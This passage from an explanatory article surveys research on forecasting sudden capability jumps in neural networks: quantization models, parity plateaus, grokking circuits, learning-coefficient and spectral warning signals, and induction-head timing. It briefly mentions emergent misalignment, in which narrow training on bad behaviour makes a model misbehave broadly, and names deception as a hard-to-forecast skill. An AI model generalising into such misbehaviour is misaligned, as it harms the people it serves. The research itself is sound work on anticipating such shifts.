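where η is the learning rate. Each weight grows at a speed proportional to the other. When *b* is tiny, changing *a* hardly affects the output, so *a* barely moves, and the reverse is also true. As either weight grows, it speeds up the other.

If the two weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and the equations combine into dR/dt = 2ηpR(S − R). The solution is a logistic curve:

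R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηpSt))

where R₀ is the strength at the start. Growth is roughly exponential at first, fastest at the midpoint, where the skill has half its final strength, and slow again near the end. With only one weight per skill, the strength would instead grow fastest at the very beginning, and there would be no plateau.

Frequency enters only through the product *pt*, so a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. Suppose there are five skills, their frequencies fall as k^−1.6, and each starts at 1% of its final strength. The formula then gives:

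| Skill | Share of examples | Time to midpoint, first skill = 1 | Strength when the first skill is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 1.4% |

The fifth skill takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first. When the first is half learned, the fifth has gone only from 1% to 1.4% learned.

The strength follows a smooth curve with no critical point, so this is not a phase transition in the physics sense. The rise looks more abrupt when the starting strength is lower. Going from 10% to 90% takes nearly as long as the wait for the midpoint if a skill starts at 1%, and about half as long as that wait if it starts at 0.01%.

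### Five skills timed from one

A real network has to learn which three bits matter for each skill, rather than starting with a ready-made function for it. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on one parity task, found that it learned about 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted, and slowed the formula's predictions by that factor. They then trained networks on five parity tasks whose frequencies fell as k^−1.6. With no further adjustment, the slowed formula closely matched when each skill began to improve.

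The same approach worked for the other two resources. About 800 examples were enough for a network to learn one skill, and four hidden neurons were enough to hold it. Both figures were measured on one skill but also held for networks trained on five. In a separate experiment with a transformer, the time at which the *k*th skill reached 5% of its final strength also followed the predicted power law.

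These are real predictions, because the calibration used only one of the five skills. But each skill was a parity of three bits out of 32, so all five were equally hard and one correction could work for all of them. Abilities in language differ in difficulty as well as frequency, so the time a model takes to learn one might be a poor predictor of the time it takes to learn another.

The networks also took longer to finish learning each skill than the formula predicts, because several neurons contribute to a skill and some of them learn slowly. When a network has too few examples of a skill, the formula predicts that it will learn the skill at partial strength, such as 29% with half the required number. The real networks changed more abruptly as the number of examples grew. Nam and colleagues suggest that a network may treat a handful of rare examples as noise in the more common skills.

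### Early growth during training

Along the training axis, the solvable model predicts a precursor. A skill's strength grows from the first step, but from such a small base that the growth is easy to miss:

| Time, as a share of the wait for the midpoint | Strength, starting at 1% | Strength, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 75% | 24% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
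| 125% | 76% | 91% |

Two early measurements would be enough to forecast the midpoint, because the logarithm of R/(S − R) rises in a straight line and reaches zero there. A developer who measured a strength of 1% of S at the start and 3% some time later could expect the midpoint at about four times that interval from the start.

Strength is the correlation between the output and the correct answer, so this is a forecast of graded behaviour. Measuring it takes a large test. With 10,000 questions, the random error in a measured strength is about 1% if the rest of the output varies about as much as the target does. Detecting a strength of 0.1% would take more than a million questions. The developer must also know which skill to test for.

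The solvable model has a deeper problem as a guide to early behaviour. Because Nam and colleagues supplied the skill functions, its output has the correct sign from the start, and training only makes the output larger. The model would therefore get a perfect score before any training on a test that checked only the sign. The slowed formula corrects for the time a network needs to find the right function, but it does not describe how the network finds it. How a network learns a single parity, and whether anything measurable improves while it is learning, is a separate question. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, a 2025 paper on networks trained without repeated data, describes internal features that form gradually before a network suddenly masters the whole task.

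### No trace beyond capacity

New skills are harder to forecast across network sizes. If each skill needs four neurons, the solvable model with 12 neurons learns the three most common skills completely and has zero strength on the fourth, however long it trains. With 14 neurons, it reaches half strength on the fourth and still has none on the fifth. Only a network within a few neurons of the required size would show any sign of the next skill in its behaviour.

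A developer could still forecast the jump from the skill's frequency. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. That frequency, combined with the model sizes at which more common skills appeared, gives the skill's place in the order. With the exponent measured on Pythia, a skill a tenth as common as another should need about 8.4 times as many parameters and ten times as much data. But the frequency is hard to estimate. A developer can search the training text for three-digit sums, but not for every passage that a skill at planning or deception would help to predict.

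Small networks also follow this order less strictly than the theory assumes. Nam and colleagues found large differences between runs when they varied the number of neurons, because networks occasionally learned a rarer skill in place of a more common one. Michaud and colleagues also saw noisy results when they varied network size, and suspected that the starting weights partly determine which quanta a network learns. Training several small networks might therefore reveal a skill that a single one would miss.

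A small model may also lack a skill only because it learns more slowly than a large one. If so, its strength on the skill should already be growing. The quantization model leaves out this possibility because it treats extra parameters only as room for more skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) revises the theory so that parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of quanta, which makes the benefit of a larger model depend on the amount of data. The paper presents its formula as a smooth interpolation between the two limits, and the quantization model does not uniquely determine that interpolation.

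### Skills that affect one another

The timing forecasts assume that skills develop independently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), three of whom also co-wrote the quantization paper, found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that even unrelated skills may not. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and performance on it began to improve rapidly only when the network had finished learning the common one.

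The training method seems to be the cause. Nam and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent, in which a rare skill always produces small updates. Developers more often use methods such as Adam, which rescale the updates. In an extreme version of this rescaling, every parameter moves by a fixed amount, and only the direction depends on the data. Until the network learns a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the directions. After that, the rare skill determines them, and the network learns it at full speed, however rare it is.

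If a model learned skills strictly one after another in this way, spending equally long on each, it would finish learning the fifth skill in the earlier example five times as late as the first, not 13 times. The relation between time and frequency that Michaud and colleagues measured implies about eight times. A forecast based on frequency therefore needs a correction for the training method, although the order of the skills stays the same.

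Scaling laws for language models provide a rough test of the quantization model, which predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. For the Chinchilla models, a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25. DeepMind's original fit gave 0.28, which is close, but a later refit of the same data gave 0.37. The refit is closer to the prediction of strictly sequential learning, which is that the two exponents are equal. The estimated data exponent varies too much between fits of the same data to show which account is right.

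Skills may also share parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* includes simulations with ten parameters and up to a hundred skills, where progress on one skill can help or harm another. Some skills never developed, and others ended up worse than guessing. A skill that such a network lacked the capacity to learn would therefore still leave a misleading trace.

Minniti and colleagues revise the theory to account for skills that depend on one another. The time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and its difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For instance, raising a number to the eighth power is much easier for a network that can already square numbers. When they trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, it tended to learn the more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.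 Even among these tasks, frequency explains much of the order but not all of it.

They then paired simple parity tasks with harder ones that build on them. When the harder tasks were 1.1 times as common as the simple ones, the network learned the simple ones first, although frequency alone would have put them slightly later. When the harder tasks were five times as common, the network learned most of the harder ones first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the simple ones. So if a harder skill is very common in the training text, a developer who expects the simpler skill it builds on to appear first could miss it.

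This revision also offers a reason for the power law in frequency, which Michaud and colleagues assumed. More specialised skills are more numerous, but each is used less often. If each level of specialisation has three times as many skills as the level above, and each skill is used a quarter as often, frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.26. Minniti and colleagues tested their account on networks of different widths and got exponents within 6% of the prediction, but they had built the relation between depth and frequency into the data. Brill's percolation theory attributes the same power law to clusters in the data.

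### What counts as one quantum

Researchers define the skills in the parity experiments, but in language nobody knows whether addition is one quantum or whether carrying a digit is a separate one. If researchers can divide skills after seeing the curves, the theory can explain any curve. The method used to find quanta in the Pythia model does not solve this problem, because the researchers had to choose the number of groups, which was 400 for their main examples.

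Minniti and colleagues define a quantum as whatever a particular network acquires in a single coordinated change. This makes quanta discrete by definition, so the substantive claim is that a small number of them, reused across many examples, can account for what the network does. They tested this on a transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They used the training checkpoints to work out which predictions had improved together and when.

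This gave 13 candidate quanta. The network acquired three of them almost immediately and the others mostly between steps 250 and 1,500. A replacement model built from the 13 made the same top prediction as the transformer about 85% of the time. In a finer breakdown, quanta learned later tended to be less frequent, as the theory predicts, although the method did not require that order.

The number 13 depends on a threshold, however. The researchers stopped adding quanta when the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation in a layer, and the finer breakdown had 22. The method also assumes that each prediction either uses a quantum or doesn't, so it could not have detected partial use. Number names follow a short set of rules, so they suit a theory of discrete units much better than ordinary text does. Minniti and colleagues have not yet shown that a second training run would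 produce the same quanta, or that the method works on a language model.

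## Hidden progress during plateaus

Gradient descent moves each weight by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss, so training slows wherever the loss is nearly flat. This produces a plateau, in which the loss on a task hardly falls, but the network may still be changing. On several small tasks, researchers have found that the structure behind a sudden success was growing inside the network long before any score improved.

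### Why training stalls and then speeds up

Many plateaus begin near a saddle point. A mountain pass is a saddle point, because the ground there is level but falls towards the valleys on two sides and rises towards the peaks on the other two. A network slightly off the saddle in a downhill direction moves away at a speed proportional to its distance:

x(t) = x₀ e^(ct)

Here x₀ is the starting distance and *c* measures how strongly the loss curves downwards. With x₀ = 0.0001 and *c* = 1, the network takes 9.2 units of time to reach a distance of one, and it covers half of that distance in the last 0.7 units.

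The solvable model of Nam and colleagues has a saddle of this kind where both of a skill's weights are zero. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn, can pass a series of saddles. They learn one pattern in the data at a time, with a plateau before each, so their loss falls in steps.

### A signal too weak to see

Nam and colleagues' model does not explain how a network discovers which bits matter in a parity task. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their networks receive *n* random bits and must determine whether the number of ones among *k* of them is odd or even. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. The loss is flat because finding only two of the three bits does not help predict the answer, as in the earlier parity tasks.

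The researchers tried 15 network designs on tasks with 10 to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every task in at least a fifth of its runs. Most designs stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

The networks don't seem to have found the right set by luck. A random guess is as likely to be right on the first try as on any later one, so if the networks had been guessing, some runs should have succeeded almost at once. None of the million runs did. The length of the wait also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

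Barak and colleagues trace the success to a small gradient that the loss curve doesn't show. Suppose the bits are written as +1 and −1 and only bits *A* and *B* matter, so the answer is *A* × *B*. Take a neuron that starts with equal weights on all the bits, so that it is active when most of them are +1. The gradient on a bit's weight depends on how well the answer multiplied by that bit correlates with the neuron's activity. For *A*, this product is *A* × *B* × *A*, which equals *B*, and *B* correlates with the majority because it is one of the bits counted. For an irrelevant bit *C*, the product is *A* × *B* × *C*, which correlates with the majority far more weakly. With 51 bits, the average gradient is 49 times as large on a relevant weight as on an irrelevant one.

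The push from any single example is mostly noise. Over *t* examples, the signal grows in proportion to *t* and the noise only in proportion to √t, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many examples to detect. This explains how the length of the plateau depends on the task. If four of the 51 bits matter instead of two, the signal is 49 times weaker, and detecting it takes about 2,400 times as many examples. With ten times as many input bits, the number of examples needed grows about tenfold when two bits matter and about a thousandfold when four do. In general, if *k* of *n* input bits matter, it grows roughly as *n* to the power *k* − 1. The measured plateaus also lengthened as a power of *n*, with a higher power for larger *k*, though for large *n* they lengthened faster than a single power law predicts.

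### Growth that feeds on itself

A weak signal explains the long wait but not the speed of the jump. For that, Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that divides the bits into *k* groups, each with one relevant bit. It adds up the weighted bits in each group and multiplies the *k* sums together. The relevant weights then grow according to

dv₁/dt = v₂ × v₃ × … × vₖ

and the same for the others, so each weight grows at a speed equal to the product of the rest. If three bits matter and their weights all start at v₀, the solution is

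v = v₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1/v₀

The weights double by the time *t* is half of *T*, and double again by three quarters of *T*. They would become infinite at *T*, because the loss in this analysis keeps rewarding a larger output. Meanwhile the irrelevant weights stay where they started. With 101 bits in each group and every weight starting at one, the formulas give:

| Time, as a share of *T* | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
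|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.03% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 93% |
| 99% | 100 | 100% |

Accuracy stays below 51% for about 71% of the time. With 10,001 bits in each group, it stays there for 97% of the time. Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the groups get larger, if at least three bits matter.

The jump can be predicted from the weights well in advance. In the example, 1/v falls in a straight line and reaches zero at *T*, so two early measurements would be enough to forecast the jump. But making those measurements requires knowing which bits are relevant, which is already the solution. The researchers therefore also tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew while the loss was flat, and it grew in a clearly different way than in a network trained on noise. Measuring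 it requires no knowledge of the solution, but it shows only that the network is learning something.

The plateau also depends on the network. The error fell from the start in two of the designs, both fairly wide networks whose neurons compute polynomials.

### A finished circuit that the score does not show

Grokking involves a second kind of hidden progress. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They repeatedly showed it the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

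The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a position on a clock with 113 hours, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. First it converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is 2π/113 times a whole number called the frequency. It combines these with standard identities, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

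Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network therefore adds the waves for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which peak together only at the correct answer. Removing any one of the five from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it.

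Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could measure it separately at every stage of training. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output, to measure how well the circuit would do alone. To measure how well the network could do from memory, excluded loss removes those five frequencies and tests the rest of the output on the training pairs.

| Measure | Epochs 0–1,400: memorisation | Epochs 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Epochs 9,400–14,000: cleanup |
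|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Loss on unseen pairs | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly |

Both new measures changed thousands of epochs before the loss on unseen pairs did. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network was switching from memory to the circuit even on pairs it already got right. The circuit was in place by the time the score jumped, and the main change then was that the network discarded its memorised answers, which had been overwhelming the circuit's output.

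Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive both later phases, because the circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does. In a run without weight decay or any similar rule, excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently never formed.

### Repeated and fresh data

Grokking is an imperfect model of how language models learn, because they see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on a constant supply of new five-digit sums, it had nothing to memorise, and its training and test losses coincided. The loss still fell in abrupt steps, each from learning one digit of the answer. One step was invisible in the average loss because it overlapped with another. The network grokked when it had only 700 sums to learn from. On modular addition, the delay between memorising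 and generalising disappeared when the training set contained at least 60% of all pairs.

In grokking, then, a circuit forms gradually while a memorised solution delays its effect. Pretraining on fresh text mostly lacks this delay. Without memorised answers to mask it, a working circuit would lower the loss at once, so a developer is unlikely to find a finished circuit thousands of steps before the score improves. Any hidden progress would have to occur while the circuit's parts are still too weak to be useful, as in the parity task.

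Nanda and colleagues suggest that parts of a model that depend on each other can speed up each other's learning. An induction head is almost useless until another head supplies it with information about previous tokens, and that other head may be useless alone. If each improves slightly by chance, the other becomes more useful, and both then improve faster. They present this as a hypothesis, but it has the same form as the growth law for parity, where how fast each weight grows depends on the other weights.

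### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, provides a way to track such changes without first knowing the circuit. It covers models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss low.

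It is defined using the region of nearby parameter settings that raise a trained network's loss by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. If the network has two parameters and the loss rises quadratically with both, λ is 1, so cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the volume to a hundredth. If only one of them affects the loss, λ is one half, and the volume shrinks only to a tenth. A low λ means many changes to the parameters make no difference to the loss, so the solution is simple.

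The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they explain the data. After *n* examples, this learner prefers the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose that a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ 10 higher. The two are equally good at about 9,100 examples. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the learner favours the simple solution by about 19,000 to one at 8,000 examples, and the complicated one by about 2,700 to one at 10,000. Neither solution changes, but the learner switches abruptly from the simple one to the complicated one, much as in Zhao's picture of two valleys.

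Ordinary training follows a single path through the parameters, and the formula depends on the number of examples, not training steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection to gradient descent conjectural, but reports that sudden improvements in reinforcement learning coincided with rapid rises in the estimated λ.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They estimated λ at many checkpoints and divided training at the points where its curve levelled off. Only then did they look for changes in the model:

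| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to make better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

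This is good evidence that λ tracks real changes, since the researchers did not need to know about induction heads to find the boundaries. Other seeds gave similar stages. λ is less useful as a warning, because the boundaries roughly coincide with changes in the model instead of preceding them, and nothing in the curve identifies the next ability. The direction in which λ moves is also unreliable. It fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the induction circuit was forming, although the transitions that the theory usually describes make it rise. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for this.

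One early sign appeared between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state. At that point, neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any trace of the circuit.

A second, smaller transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its λ fell between about steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The fall in λ reflected a change that was not visible in the average loss.

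### Losses that move together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer proposed an indicator that requires much less computation. They choose a fixed set of test examples, called probes, and record the loss on each one at regular intervals during training. Over a sliding window of steps, they calculate the covariance matrix of these losses, which shows which ones rise and fall together. Its eigenvalues give the size of each independent pattern of joint movement.

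The warning signal, called the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of these eigenvalues. A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active. If four eigenvalues all equal 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If they are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, one pattern accounts for nearly all the movement, so the heat capacity is 2.43 and the participation ratio is 1.2. *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a LessWrong post that explains the paper, argues that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should start to move together before the ability works well enough to lower them.

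Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of continuous transitions. As such a transition approaches, the valley around the network's current state flattens, so the pull back towards the bottom weakens. If the curvature falls to a quarter of its former value, disturbances take four times as long to die away and fluctuations have four times the variance. In a first-order transition, both valleys can stay steep throughout, so there may be no warning of this kind. The post argues that one can at best detect when the network finds the new valley, before it has moved far along it.

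According to the post, the signal worked in all four settings the researchers tried: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. But nearly all the tests used transitions the researchers already knew about and could reproduce. Such tests can't establish how often the signal would appear when no jump follows. One reader objected that learning a skill gradually might also make one eigenvalue dominate, in which case the signal would indicate learning in general rather than an approaching jump.

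The signal also depends on the probes. A small random sample was enough for these simple tasks, but a large model might develop an ability that none of the probes tests.

Other theorists look for the same kind of concentration in the weights. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) aim to explain why a few directions come to stand out in trained networks by treating training as the evolution of random matrices under noisy updates. Bi and colleagues' order parameter for grokking measured a similar concentration in the network's activity.

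### Measures designed in hindsight

All this work predicts hidden internal progress, and the small experiments support that prediction. However, researchers designed the most informative measures only after they knew the final circuit.

Restricted loss is the clearest case, because calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different seeds, and each learned its own set of three or four frequencies. Two of them shared no frequencies with the first network, and the other two shared one each. A restricted loss based on the first network's frequencies would therefore have missed most or all of the progress in the others.

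The researchers also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever frequencies those are. This measure carries over to other seeds, but it was less useful as an early warning because it rose slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup, when the score was already jumping. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular subtraction, a closely related task, also rely on frequencies outside the main set, so their restricted loss is much worse than their actual loss.

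Measures that need no knowledge of the circuit, such as λ or the distance the weights have moved, can't identify which ability is forming. As a compromise, Nanda and colleagues suggest working out a circuit in a small model and then looking for its parts in a larger one. This could work for circuits that form in much the same way in most models, as induction heads seem to. It would not help with an ability that appears only in models too large to study.

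Nanda and colleagues concede that they cannot calculate when a transition will happen. All five of their networks finished memorising at about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

### Too early or too small

A small model that scores at chance may be on a plateau, or it may lack the capacity for the task. More training would help only in the first case. The score alone can be misleading, as in Barak and colleagues' experiments with a parity of three bits out of 40. Networks with one or two neurons were too small to represent this parity, so the researchers counted them as successful once they reached 55% accuracy. A larger network in the middle of its plateau still scores about 50%, so a test at that point would rank it below a small network that had reached 55%, although only the larger one can go on to solve the task.

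Once a network was large enough, extra neurons helped only a little. Barak and colleagues tried networks with up to three million neurons, and the typical wait stopped getting shorter at large widths. Widening the network mainly made unusually long waits rarer. For this task, then, a network with enough neurons mostly needs more training time. The same may not hold for language models, where larger models often learn from fewer tokens.

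Internal measures can help distinguish a network on a plateau from one that has used up its capacity on other skills. Over four times as many training steps, random drift moves a weight about twice as far, while a steady signal moves it about four times as far. Only the network on the plateau should show a steady signal. In a language model, though, thousands of other skills move the weights at the same time, so the measure would have to be specific to the ability in question.

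Training the small model for longer settles the question only if its score rises, because a plateau can last longer than anyone could realistically train the model. By the parity estimate, a network that takes a day of training to find four relevant bits among 51 would need nearly three years to find four among 510.

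## Sudden formation of attention patterns

Many plateaus in transformer training end when the model learns which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. Attention heads make this selection. A head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from each token so far. It scores every key by how well it matches the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head outputs the average of the values using these weights. At the start of training the pattern is close to uniform, and in many experiments it later narrows to a few tokens quite suddenly.

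### Two heads that need each other

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches the word "Mrs" again. An induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" by copying the word that followed the earlier "Mrs". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each word into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also contains information about "Mrs". The induction head then attends to that position because it contains information about the current word.

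Without the previous-token head, the key at "Dursley" contains no information about "Mrs", so the induction head has nothing to match. Without the induction head, the previous-token head may still help the model predict common phrases, but not a name newly introduced in the text. Training therefore does little to develop either head until the other exists.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower their loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the 500th token went from at most 1.16 times as predictable as the 50th to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. Predictions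 improved mainly on repeated phrases and got worse where a phrase began as before but ended differently. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict.

Every model with at least two layers went through this transition, and all of them, including one with 13 billion parameters, reached about the same difference of 0.4. The ability therefore appears abruptly during training but hardly changes with model size once a model has a second layer.

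In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat the test on their largest models, where other circuits may have formed at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that disabling a head in a finished model shows that the model relies on it at that point, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. The matching timing is also weaker evidence than it would be from 34 independent runs, because models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order.

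### A real limit of depth

One-layer models never formed induction heads. An attention score depends only on the current token and the token the head might attend to. In a one-layer model, no earlier layer has added information about neighbouring tokens, so the score for "Dursley" can't depend on the "Mrs" before it, however long the model trains.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

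new key at position j = σ × (key at j) + (1 − σ) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learned its own σ, a number between zero and one. This small change serves the same function as the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough. With the change, one-layer models developed the ability, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is better evidence of cause than the matching timing, because changing when the circuit formed also changed when the ability appeared.

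Wei and colleagues' suggestion that some problems need a minimum number of layers therefore holds for induction in ordinary transformers. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a result that one layer can perform the task if its internal vectors are exponentially larger. In practice, though, observing a one-layer model doesn't reveal what a two-layer model will do.

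### Why the circuit forms suddenly

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studies a task that requires the same circuit. A two-layer attention network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and then an item that matches one of the eight. It must output the matching item's label, which is one of 32 possible labels. Many of the items are new, so the network can't rely on memorized labels.

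Reddy reduced the network to three adjustable strengths. The first, *a*, sets how strongly a label attends to the item before it. The second, *b*, sets how strongly the final item attends to a label that carries a trace of a matching item. The third, *c*, sets how well the last part of the network recognises labels. With *N* items in the text, they combine as follows:

s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + N)

y = b × s

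z = c × (eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N)

Here *s* is the share of a label's attention that goes to its own item, *y* is the resulting match score, and *z* is the correct label's advantage over the other labels in the text. Each line uses the result of the one before it, so the effect of each of the three strengths depends on the other two. If *c* is 20, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 6% when *a* and *b* are both zero. Raising *a* alone to 5 doesn't change this probability, while raising *b* alone to 5 increases it to 14%. Raising both to 5 increases it to almost 100%.

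*a*, *b* and *c* all start near zero. The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is zero while *b* is zero, and the slope with respect to *b* is zero while *c* is zero. At first only *c* can grow, because recognising labels lets the network rule out the 24 labels that are not in the text. It grows slowly, and the network's accuracy rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. As *c* grows, the slope with respect to *b* steepens, then the slope with respect to *a*, and the loss drops suddenly. As in the parity networks, the parts of this network speed up each other's growth.

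The slow phase visibly precedes the jump and also seems to help cause it. When Reddy put every possible label in every text, the network could no longer gain anything by ruling labels out, and only two of six runs found the full solution. The other four settled on a poor one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, by contrast, a partial solution appears to delay the better one. Its transformers first predict tokens by how often they have appeared in the current text, then switch rapidly to predicting them from the preceding token. A partial solution therefore suggests that a model is partway through learning a task, but it doesn't show how soon the model will finish.

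Attention patterns were of limited use for predicting the jump in Reddy's experiment, because the patterns of both heads sharpened just as accuracy jumped. The second layer began to attend more to labels than to items during the slow phase, but in the simplified model the jump still occurred when Reddy prevented this. An early change in attention can therefore accompany a jump without contributing to it.

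### What sets the date

Aoyama and colleagues found that they could calculate when induction heads would form before training began. The number of updates to the weights depends on the batch size *B*, which is the number of texts per update, and the context size *C*, which is the number of tokens per text:

updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by *B* × *C* gives the number of tokens:

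| Batch size | Context size | Updates before heads form | Tokens before heads form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, the attention patterns form after fewer updates but more tokens, because each additional text in a batch adds less than the one before. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a developer could predict when the patterns will form in a large model by training a small one with the same batch and context size.

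The last row matches the settings of the Pythia models, so their heads should begin to form about 0.3% of the way through training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined one of those models and two others of similar size, and found induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in all three. The formula is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. Those models trained on roughly a million tokens per update, in texts of 8,192 tokens, so the formula predicts that heads form after about 0.4 billion tokens, but they formed after 2.5 billion or more. The models also trained on longer texts than the models used to fit the formula, encoded position in an unusual way, and had a learning rate that rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The formula doesn't account for learning rates, so it may need refitting for each training recipe.

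The text itself decides whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two rates. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, like the second "Mrs". Reliability is how often the same token then follows again. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens offer a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. The number of repeated pairs alone doesn't determine whether induction heads form. They formed when 10% of tokens offered a chance to copy and copying was right 90% of the time, but not when those two percentages were swapped, although both texts contain equally many repeated pairs.

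Experiments that change the training data also show that repetition matters. In *Patterning* (2026), induction heads barely formed when researchers suppressed the tokens that induction would predict, and they formed sooner and more strongly when those tokens were given more weight. But no special batch of text sets off the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from before or after the jump worked just as well when researchers moved them into the window where the heads emerged. The heads continued to develop even when researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window.

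### Inside the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked more closely at the plateau before a jump. In their main task, a transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. They trained the model on new examples at every step, so memorisation could not hide any progress.

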